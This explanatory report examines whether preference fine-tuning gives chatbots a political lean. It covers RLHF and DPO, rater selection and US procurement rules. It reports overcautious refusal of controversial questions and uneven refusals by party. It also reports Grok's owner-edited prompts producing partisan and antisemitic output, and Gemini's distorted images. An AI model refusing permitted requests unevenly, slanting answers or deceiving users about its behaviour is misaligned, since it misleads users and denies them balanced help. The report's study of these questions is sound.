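# Does preference fine-tuning give chatbots a political ideology? The critiques and how to test them

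## How chatbots are trained and what a political lean is

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and similar chatbots are language models that their makers have trained further to act as assistants. Critics of several political persuasions say this further training also teaches the models partisan views. They most often blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. RLHF is one form of preference fine-tuning, which is training on judgements of which answer is better. Assessing the critics' claim requires knowing where in training a political lean could arise and what would count as one.

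### From raw text to example answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and repeating this step produces a passage, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training assistants. In pretraining, the first stage, the model is trained to make these predictions on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. The developer chooses the collections and the filters, and most of the people who wrote the text did not know they were contributing.

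The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever voice its opening suggests. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave sentence openings to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base version continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, and "The ACLU fights for" as if the civil liberties group were writing, using "we". It continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, and an opening on abortion access with the claim that access should be a right. A base model has many political voices rather than a settled one. The assistant version of the same model mostly responded to political openings with neutral descriptions and lists of arguments. All the training that separates the two versions is called post-training.

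Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. Later recipes are much larger and rely less on people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, starts with about a million examples. According to Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of these are synthetic, written by models including OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's choices about GPT-4o can therefore influence a model that OpenAI did not train.

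### Turning comparisons into rewards

Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, so developers also collect comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A rater is the person or model that makes these judgements.

Training needs a number for each answer, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, which raters' choices reflect with some noise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on this model. If two answers to the same prompt have hidden scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

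$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. If the scores are equal, raters split evenly. With a gap of 1, about 73% choose the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, about 88% do. The developer then trains a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability.

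According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, that single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the rating interface. The reward model does not score politics separately. If answers with a certain slant win more comparisons, the slant can raise the score, whether raters liked the slant itself or something that tends to come with it, such as a gentler tone.

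RLHF next trains the assistant, $\pi_\theta$, to produce answers that score well without moving far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty: $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. The ideal solution has a simple form:

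$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", because the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. Any lean in the finished assistant therefore depends on both the starting model and the rewards. If the rewards do not distinguish between two slants, the old balance between them stays the same. When $\beta$ is small, a slant that only a narrow majority of raters prefer can appear in a large majority of the assistant's answers.

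Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target by rewriting the reward in terms of the assistant's own probabilities, so that a developer can fit the assistant to the preference pairs directly. If $q(y)$ is the assistant's probability of giving an answer divided by the starting model's, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big)$$

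DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 with SFT, DPO and a filtering step, and Tam points out that it used no reinforcement learning at any stage. A critic who blames RLHF for that model's politics is therefore wrong about the method, though the politics may still come from post-training.

### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank about whose judgements shaped InstructGPT. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons, and the first people on the customer waitlist were OpenAI employees. Raters agreed about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single rater, so the label on a disputed question often depended on which rater received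 it.

The researchers also screened the raters. Candidates flagged "sensitive" text, which included political content, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels. This is a weaker filter than choosing raters by their politics, since two people can agree that a passage is sensitive and disagree about whether it is right. But it did favour people who judged sensitivity the way OpenAI's staff did. The researchers applied a similar cutoff to candidates' rankings of answers for overall quality.

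Outsiders rarely learn this much about newer models. Developers now buy much of their preference data from specialist vendors, and the detailed instructions they agree on normally stay private. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. No one outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models.

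### A model as the judge

AI feedback replaces some of the human raters with a language model that applies written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI*, working at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They then had it criticise each reply under a principle picked at random and rewrite the reply. For example, they asked it to identify ways in which the reply was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". They used the rewritten replies as examples for SFT.

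In a second phase, a model received a prompt, two answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question, and picked the better answer under that principle. Its choices became the preference data for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. A reward model was then trained on both sets of data, and reinforcement learning followed as in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers chose around ten principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and they wanted a wider set of people to redo the list before anyone relied on it. A rule against harmful answers does not specify whether a blunt argument for lower immigration is harmful, so the verdict also depends on what the judging model learned about the word "harmful" in its own training.

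Anthropic now publishes a much longer document of this kind, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that the company uses the constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

### Checkable tasks and the system prompt

Much recent post-training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether code passes its tests or whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, so nobody has to give an opinion on the response. The developer chooses the problems and the checks. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 such prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through far more of this training, followed by a final round that mixed checkable problems with ordinary preference rewards. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them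 into one; Kimi K3, another Chinese model, drew on nine. This training may still change a model's political answers, even though maths problems leave little obvious room for politics.

The system prompt, added after all training, is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places ahead of every conversation and can change quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes system prompts that ask for balanced information and neutral terms, and reports that they can make a substantial difference, but not reliably. Businesses that build on Claude can write their own. This complicates comparisons between chatbots. When Anthropic compared six models, it ran Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without, so a gap in the scores could come from the prompts rather than from training.

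### Where a lean could enter

A model has a political lean if its output consistently tends towards one side of political disputes. A lean could enter at seven points, and several of them could shift the output at once, in the same direction or in opposite ones.

| Point of entry | A lean would enter here if |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | the collection holds more writing, or more persuasive writing, from one side |
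| Example answers | the people or models that write them handle the two sides' requests differently |
| Choice of raters | the raters prefer one side's answers more often than users at large would |
| Instructions to raters | rules about harm, respect or truth count more often against one side's ordinary arguments |
| Written principles | a principle favours one side's values, openly or through its choice of words |
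| Judging model | the model resolves vague principles in one side's favour |
| System prompt | the standing instructions ask for a slant, or produce one while aiming at something else |

Some political leans in chatbots would be deliberate and others would not. Anthropic has aimed for neutrality by rewarding Claude in training for matching a list of character traits, one of which is to answer so that people "could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A developer could use the same technique to train a chatbot to sound partisan.

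Unintended effects of training are harder to spot. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it at high speed. They had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that raters had therefore rewarded hedging and the reward model had learned to do the same. Bai and colleagues described a more politically significant habit. An earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, which they traced to raters rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts. Neither team was trying to teach a political stance. Test scores alone cannot show whether a slant is deliberate, because an accidental one can produce the same answers. Evidence of intent has to come from instructions, principles and records of training.

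### Four meanings of "political bias"

People who say a chatbot has a political bias may mean any of four things. The first is the opinions it states when asked, for example when told to agree or disagree with a proposition about taxes. The second is slant in ordinary answers, as when a user asks how a minimum wage works and the answer gives one side's considerations at length and the other's in a sentence. The third is unequal willingness to help, as when a chatbot writes a campaign speech for one party but declines to write one for the other. The fourth is factual error that favours one side.

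Each can occur without the others. A model may pick left-wing options on a questionnaire and still write balanced essays. Tam suggests this explains why studies with fixed answer choices find a left lean, while open-ended prompts to Llama 3.1 produced neutral text. An answer can also be slanted even if every fact in it is correct.

Developers' own tests cover only some of these kinds of bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores answers on five axes. One is personal political expression, in which the model gives political opinions as its own. Three are forms of slant in ordinary answers: asymmetric coverage, language that amplifies the user's slant, and language that dismisses the user's viewpoint. The fifth, political refusals, is a form of unequal help. None of the five measures factual accuracy, so a model with a low score could still be biased about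 facts, which is the kind of bias that many users would mind most.

### What a lean is measured from

Measuring a lean also requires a reference point. Some researchers use the centre of a quiz such as the Political Compass Test, which places the taker on an economic and a social axis. Others use public opinion, either the spread of answers in a survey or the position of the median voter. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that nobody has argued that either reference point is neutral.

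A different approach is to ask readers. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors did this and found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropic tests for equal treatment. It sends a model pairs of prompts that are identical except that the political side is swapped, then compares the depth and quality of the two answers. Another approach is to count how many of the views within the "Overton window", the range of publicly acceptable opinion, an answer includes.

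Stray and colleagues propose a standard called equal approval, which is based on asking people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer. They keep an answer only if no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among those answers, they look for the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. This rules out some answers that other standards would pass. A refusal may have no perceptible slant and still please nobody, and adding one group's view to an answer always improves its Overton count but may lower approval among other groups.

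These standards can conflict on the same question. If 70% of the public support a policy, an answer that mirrors opinion gives supporters most of the space, while equal treatment gives each side half. Factual questions add another standard, the state of the evidence, because giving equal space to a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one would misrepresent that evidence. For this reason, Stray and colleagues limit their study to questions of value, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, and leave out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Governments have also begun to set standards, and since July 2025 the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from federal contractors.

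*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that people will always disagree about what is neutral, because what one culture or ideology perceives as neutral another may perceive as biased. It offers eight ways to approximate neutrality instead. Even if a political lean is measured against the median voter, the result depends on the country, since an answer to the left of the median American voter may be to the right of the median Swedish voter.

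## The charge from the right and the US purchasing rules that followed

The best-known complaint about the politics of chatbots comes from American conservatives, who argue that AI companies train progressive views into their models and present the answers as neutral. In July 2025 President Donald Trump made political neutrality a condition for selling language models to the federal government, and agencies have been working out what that means since then.

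### Who makes the charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, thinks the phrase "woke AI" trivialises the problem. In a November 2025 podcast, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), he preferred "Orwellian AI". The term refers to AI that lies, distorts answers and rewrites history "to serve a current political agenda", according to The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. Sacks was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time. By May 2026 he had left that role to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, according to Metacast's *Can AI solve the problems it creates?* (2026).

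He also said on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts, that almost every model except perhaps Grok values white people less than non-white people, men less than women, and Americans less than people from other cultures. He was discussing a piece of research, and the website Rude Vulture reports that he wanted to check its methods before drawing firm conclusions. Critics also cite another researcher, David Rozado, who found that most chatbots came out left of centre on political questionnaires.

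Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, has complained for longer. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*, one of his examples is that ChatGPT declined to write a positive poem about Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. Musk also argues that political training is dangerous in itself. Sacks agreed in his May 2026 interview, saying that if developers teach a model to lie, it "can lie to us about what it's doing". The argument would apply equally to a model trained to repeat conservative falsehoods. It depends on the assumption that the training teaches a model to lie, but a rater who sincerely prefers a left-leaning answer to a question of values is not teaching the model to say anything false.

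The rhetoric has a serious argument behind it. Newspaper readers know roughly where their paper stands and can buy a different one, but a chatbot gives a single answer with no byline, and the reader cannot see what it left out. If a handful of companies hire similar staff and contractors, their products could all lean the same way without anyone having planned it. Conservatives had earlier accused social media platforms of writing content guidelines to muzzle the right (Michigan Public, 2025), but a user whose post disappeared could at least see that it was gone.

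### The incidents they cite

Trump's order gives three examples but doesn't name the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so was the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

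The examples show different kinds of bias: factual error, unequal help and a stated opinion. Musk's complaint about the poem also concerns unequal help. A researcher could turn most of these examples into proper tests by swapping the group or the politician and repeating the request many times. For now they are anecdotes that spread because they were striking, and they don't show how often such responses occur or how often a model treats the other side the same way.

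The images came from Google's Gemini in 2024. Google executives apologised, and the company explained that Gemini had overcorrected for diversity, including in "cases that should clearly not show a range". Google had wanted its image generator to show a variety of people, but not to depict the Founding Fathers as Asian. Trump's order attributes the images to training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. Both accounts attribute the images to a company policy, and neither mentions raters. The case is therefore good evidence that a well-meant policy can produce absurd results, but weak evidence about how preference fine-tuning affects a chatbot's written answers.

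### Deliberate slant or by-product

Critics on the right disagree about the cause, and one critic may blame several. Sacks has blamed source text, pointing to Wikipedia, whose co-founder Larry Sanger says it excludes conservative publications such as the New York Post as trusted sources. He has also blamed Democratic-run states. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he objected to states finding ways to make developers add a "DEI layer" so that their models avoid a "disparate impact" on protected groups. A disparate impact is a worse outcome for one group, whether or not anyone intended it.

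In December 2023 the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained about Grok's "radically left-leaning explanations", and Musk blamed the internet it had learned from, which he said was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to The Independent.

Some of these explanations involve someone choosing a slant, or choosing a policy that produces one. In others the slant is a by-product of who wrote the text or who rated the answers. Each makes predictions that researchers can check:

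| Cause | Where the lean would appear | Differences between companies | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | in post-training or the system prompt | would follow managers' aims | an instruction or principle that asks for the slant, or for something that produces it |
| Raters | after preference fine-tuning | would follow who does the rating | none needed |
| Source text | already in the base model | would be small, since companies train on much of the same web | none needed |

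Grok is a useful case because its owner, Elon Musk, says he wants the left-wing lean gone. After the release of Grok 3, he was still complaining about a "woke mind virus" and said it was tough to remove. If he is right that the lean exists, progressive managers are an unlikely cause, and it is more likely a by-product of training. It could have come from web text, raters, or example answers written by other companies' models, and Grok alone cannot show which.

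Some of what critics call a political lean may also be accuracy. The Independent quotes Grok's answer that there is "no solid evidence" that Democrats have systematically imported immigrants to vote. Anyone who calls that answer biased needs evidence that Democrats have done this.

xAI also provides a clear example of a deliberate political instruction, one that protected the right. In February 2025, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had made the change without asking anyone. Users caught the line because xAI let them read the system prompt. They would have been much less likely to find the same instruction in a private rulebook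 for raters.

### What the executive order prohibits

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, at a summit co-hosted by All-In. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said at the summit, according to TheGrio's *Trump signs executive order targeting his latest DEI victim* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is more careful than the speech and allows agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

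The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or conflicting.

The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted the judgement or can readily find it.

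The word "intentionally" excludes much of what conservatives complain about. The rule prohibits a system prompt, written principle or instruction to raters that asks for a slant, but not an accidental slant from web text, the choice of raters or a judging model's idea of what is "harmful". If Musk is right about why Grok leans left, the prohibition does not cover that problem. An agency might try to rely on the requirement for neutral tools instead, but that requirement forbids models to "manipulate" responses, which also suggests a purpose. The truth-seeking requirement applies whatever the developer intended, but only to factual questions and analysis.

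Most studies of political lean measure output, so a study could find a strong lean in a model that complies with the ban on intentional encoding.

The order relies on disclosure as well as intent. Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that training produces) where practicable. Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump was intentional and partisan, but it was in a prompt that users could read. A vendor with a similar instruction could argue that it fell under the exemption for judgements that users can access, and an agency would have to rely on the rest of the order to object.

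If an agency ends a contract because the vendor still has not complied after a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor pays to decommission the model.

### The documents vendors supply

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as M-26-04, turned the order into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the memo on 11 December 2025. It divides the documents into required and optional ones.

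Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Most large developers already publish the first three, and a general email inbox can satisfy the fourth. None of the four has to include political test results.

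An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the system prompt, content filters, actions that affect factual accuracy, any training done outside the United States, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also ask for the results and methods of bias evaluations, such as Vought's example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. If the vendor has modified someone else's model, the agency can ask how.

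Neither set of items mentions raters, the instructions they receive or the preference data. The optional items are only examples, so an agency could also ask about these. But an official could follow the memo fully and still approve a model without learning anything about the raters whose judgements shaped it.

In a Lawfare article, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right for the optional bias tests, since the vendor runs them and chooses the method. But agencies have some leverage, because Vought told them to make the relevant requirements "material" to payment so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

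The guidance is looser for image generators, even though the order's leading example came from one. Agencies that buy them need only use the guidance "where practicable" to decide which documents to request.

### Two agencies write contract clauses

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, departs far from the order's test of intent. It includes a contract clause under which a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and the government can demand the results. If officials find material, systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense or the department can withhold payment.

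A contractor could breach this clause by accident, but the letter's definitions repeat the budget office's language about intentional encoding, so the letter gives contracting officers two meanings of neutrality. The clause sets no threshold for "systematically" and no reference point. It also requires factual accuracy, although an accurate model will disfavour some viewpoints. For now, the letter does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

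The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, wrote three versions of its AI contract clause. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered data protection as well as bias. It named DEI as an "ideological dogma" that systems must not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The June draft was stricter, requiring contractors to ensure that a system complied with the principles rather than only make "commercial efforts" to do so, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

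Vendors objected strongly. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) counted more than 75 comments by August. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia warned that the draft would exclude publishers of open models, who have no relationship with the government and could not meet the draft's terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, wrote that contractors who do not control a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

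These complaints are mostly about control. A reseller cannot retrain a model, so requiring the reseller to guarantee neutrality would be unreasonable however well the government defined the word. A developer can test the model and change its training. It could therefore promise to run a stated test and report the score, though it could not promise that every answer will seem neutral to every reader.

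GSA released its final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The final clause therefore keeps most of the truth-seeking principle, but contractors no longer have a general duty to ensure neutrality.

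Some provisions on bias remain. The government can run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and can suspend use of a model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in the outputs. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), it must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles on request. GSA also capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

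The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations, and that formal rulemaking will follow. The wording could therefore change again.

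Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. But the executive order still binds the agencies, so an agency that buys through GSA still has to find out whether a model complies, with less help from the contract.

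### The Pentagon's templates

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He prohibited models with ideological "tuning" that stops them from giving "objectively truthful responses". He also gave the department's AI office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. Political balance offers little guidance for assessing an adversary's intentions or recommending targets, and R Street Institute's *Tech leader* includes the objection that objectivity is hard to define when a model does either task.

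The guidance that followed in October mainly covers paperwork. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo from John Tenaglia, who is in charge of contracting policy. Tenaglia told the military services and defence agencies that they must comply with the White House directives, and supplied three templates. Officials use the first to choose which transparency requirements apply to a purchase, the second lists the documents for vendors to submit, and the third provides language for the contract. Officials can adapt all three to the risk of the purchase. As Harper describes them, the templates do not include an objectivity benchmark or a pass mark.

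### Does the order prescribe a viewpoint?

Critics object that the order is itself partisan. The Federal Register text calls DEI an "existential threat" to reliable AI and names no conservative dogma. Its description of DEI includes the use of concepts like unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". Some of these are partly matters for research. Psychologists disagree, for example, about how well unconscious bias predicts behaviour, and a model cannot explain their disagreement without using the concept. An official who took the list literally could mark down an accurate answer for using a concept on it.

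Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Order Against Woke AI Will Create Real Harm* argues that the administration is redefining neutrality "through a political lens". The article overstates the order by quoting a ban on any system that "exhibits political or ideological bias", words that do not appear in the official text. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reports that other critics warned of a chilling effect on free speech. A company might make its public chatbot more cautious about race or gender to protect its federal sales, even though the order does not require this.

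The order's defenders can reply that the government is acting as a customer. The order itself says Washington should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein stressed that the principles cover only models the government buys, so a company could still sell a "Woke GPT" to the public. Defenders can add that the order names DEI only as an example of a dogma, and that Vought left it out when he restated the principle. Sacks accuses the other side of imposing a viewpoint, saying that state laws pushing developers towards a DEI layer raise "very serious First Amendment concerns".

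This is a good answer to the charge of compulsion, but it doesn't show that the standard is neutral, because a customer can also take sides. Vought's omission of DEI from the budget office memo better supports neutrality. But the memo cannot amend the president's order, and officials who consult the order will still find DEI as its only example of dogma.

The order also specifies no reference point for neutrality, so it is unclear what the administration would accept as neutral. Sacks once shared a study which found that models rated candidates such as Trump, Argentina's Javier Milei and France's Marine Le Pen lower than voters did. He commented that AI should be "politically unbiased and strive for the truth". Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* asks whether he thinks the truth is whatever the average voter believes, and gives American support for invading Iraq in 2003 as a counterexample.

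GSA's final clause leaves the same gap. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject any content they deemed ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thought the final wording left less room for political use than the drafts had, but said an official could still use it to try to coerce a vendor.

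## Charges from the left, from civil libertarians and from outside the West

American conservatives blame post-training for chatbots that sound progressive. Other critics blame much the same training for chatbots that serve their owners' interests, refuse lawful requests, export American values or defer to governments. Several of these complaints are compatible with the conservative one.

### Company interests presented as human values

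Many developers say they train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that Anthropic researchers chose in 2021 partly because it was "simple and memorable". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that it is far too vague. Nearly everyone opposes harm, but people disagree about what is harmful, and a company that leaves the word undefined still rewards some answers over others. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they had mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. When they later had a model make such judgements, they told it to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. But a polite answer can still do harm. A tenant with no heating may need an angry letter to the landlord, and a friendly draft could leave them cold for longer.

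The paper does not favour a party, but its concerns about private power and working conditions are common on the left. The strongest form of the charge is that a few companies, most of them American, decide what counts as acceptable speech, pay other people to apply those decisions and call the result human values. On this view, written principles and instructions to raters, which the companies control directly, are mostly to blame.

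Raters' working conditions could change the ratings they give. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that raters often do precarious work, which gives them an incentive to submit the ratings they think their employers want. A rater in the Philippines might mark down a blunt answer about religion because she assumes an American client would dislike it. If this is common, surveys of raters' own politics would be a poor guide to the preferences they submit. Some underpaid raters may also pass the work to a chatbot, in which case the developer receives a model's preferences instead of a person's.

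A developer could test this by having two groups of raters judge the same answers, with one group guaranteed pay whatever they chose and the other subject to the usual quality checks. If the two groups' ratings matched, precarious work would be a poor explanation for a political lean, though the pay could still be unfair.

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined how much companies disclose about these choices by applying the same ten questions to public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The developers all had much the same goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They seldom made clear who had chosen the goals or which should take priority when they conflict, and they gave little detail on raters' backgrounds. Chalkidis calls this "corporate alignment" and argues that the word "value" is often used to present narrow service goals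 as universal ones. The survey is good evidence that companies hold the power to make these choices and disclose little about how they use it. But it can't show that the models' answers are slanted, since a company could choose its goals in private and still produce fair answers.

Another complaint from the left is that chatbots treat the political centre as neutral. An assistant that explains only the Democratic and Republican positions on health insurance leaves out people who want a national health service, and a reader might conclude that nobody serious wants one. A test of equal treatment between the two parties would miss the omission. The complaint would be weaker if answers regularly included well-supported positions from outside both parties.

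Researchers could test for commercial bias more directly by asking a chatbot for leaflets for and against a union drive, or for and against a proposal to regulate AI companies. Equal help with both sides would count against the charge. A commercial bias might not look left-wing or right-wing overall. A company that doesn't want to offend customers might prefer progressive language about race and still avoid attacks on private ownership, so conservatives and socialists could both be right about the same chatbot.

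### Grok and the power of an owner

A more concrete worry among liberals is that an owner can push a chatbot to the right. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, makes the general, nonpartisan point that whoever controls how a chatbot handles politics controls a form of political speech, and can change it without notice or any outside check on its content.

Grok is the best-documented example, because Musk has complained in public about answers he disliked and many of the changes that followed were to system prompts that outsiders could read. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, the prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the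 right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok did not answer it under the May prompt. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. Under the July prompt, which told Grok to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

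The reporters changed the instructions but kept the same questions, so their test is strong evidence that system prompts can shift a chatbot's politics. They also tested a business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions, which gave much more neutral answers. But the prompts did not move all of Grok's answers in the same direction. Those on social issues became more left-wing over the same period, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

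Other incidents also involved Grok's instructions. On 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt and Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI called the edit unauthorised and reversed it. In July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user, citing the Heritage Foundation, that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

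The cause of Grok's worst episode is less clear. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, a few days after xAI had told it to be politically incorrect. xAI blamed outdated code that had, for 16 hours, left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by The Post Millennial. PolitiFact thought Grok's training and the material it aggregates had probably played a role. Either explanation could be true even if raters had not preferred such answers.

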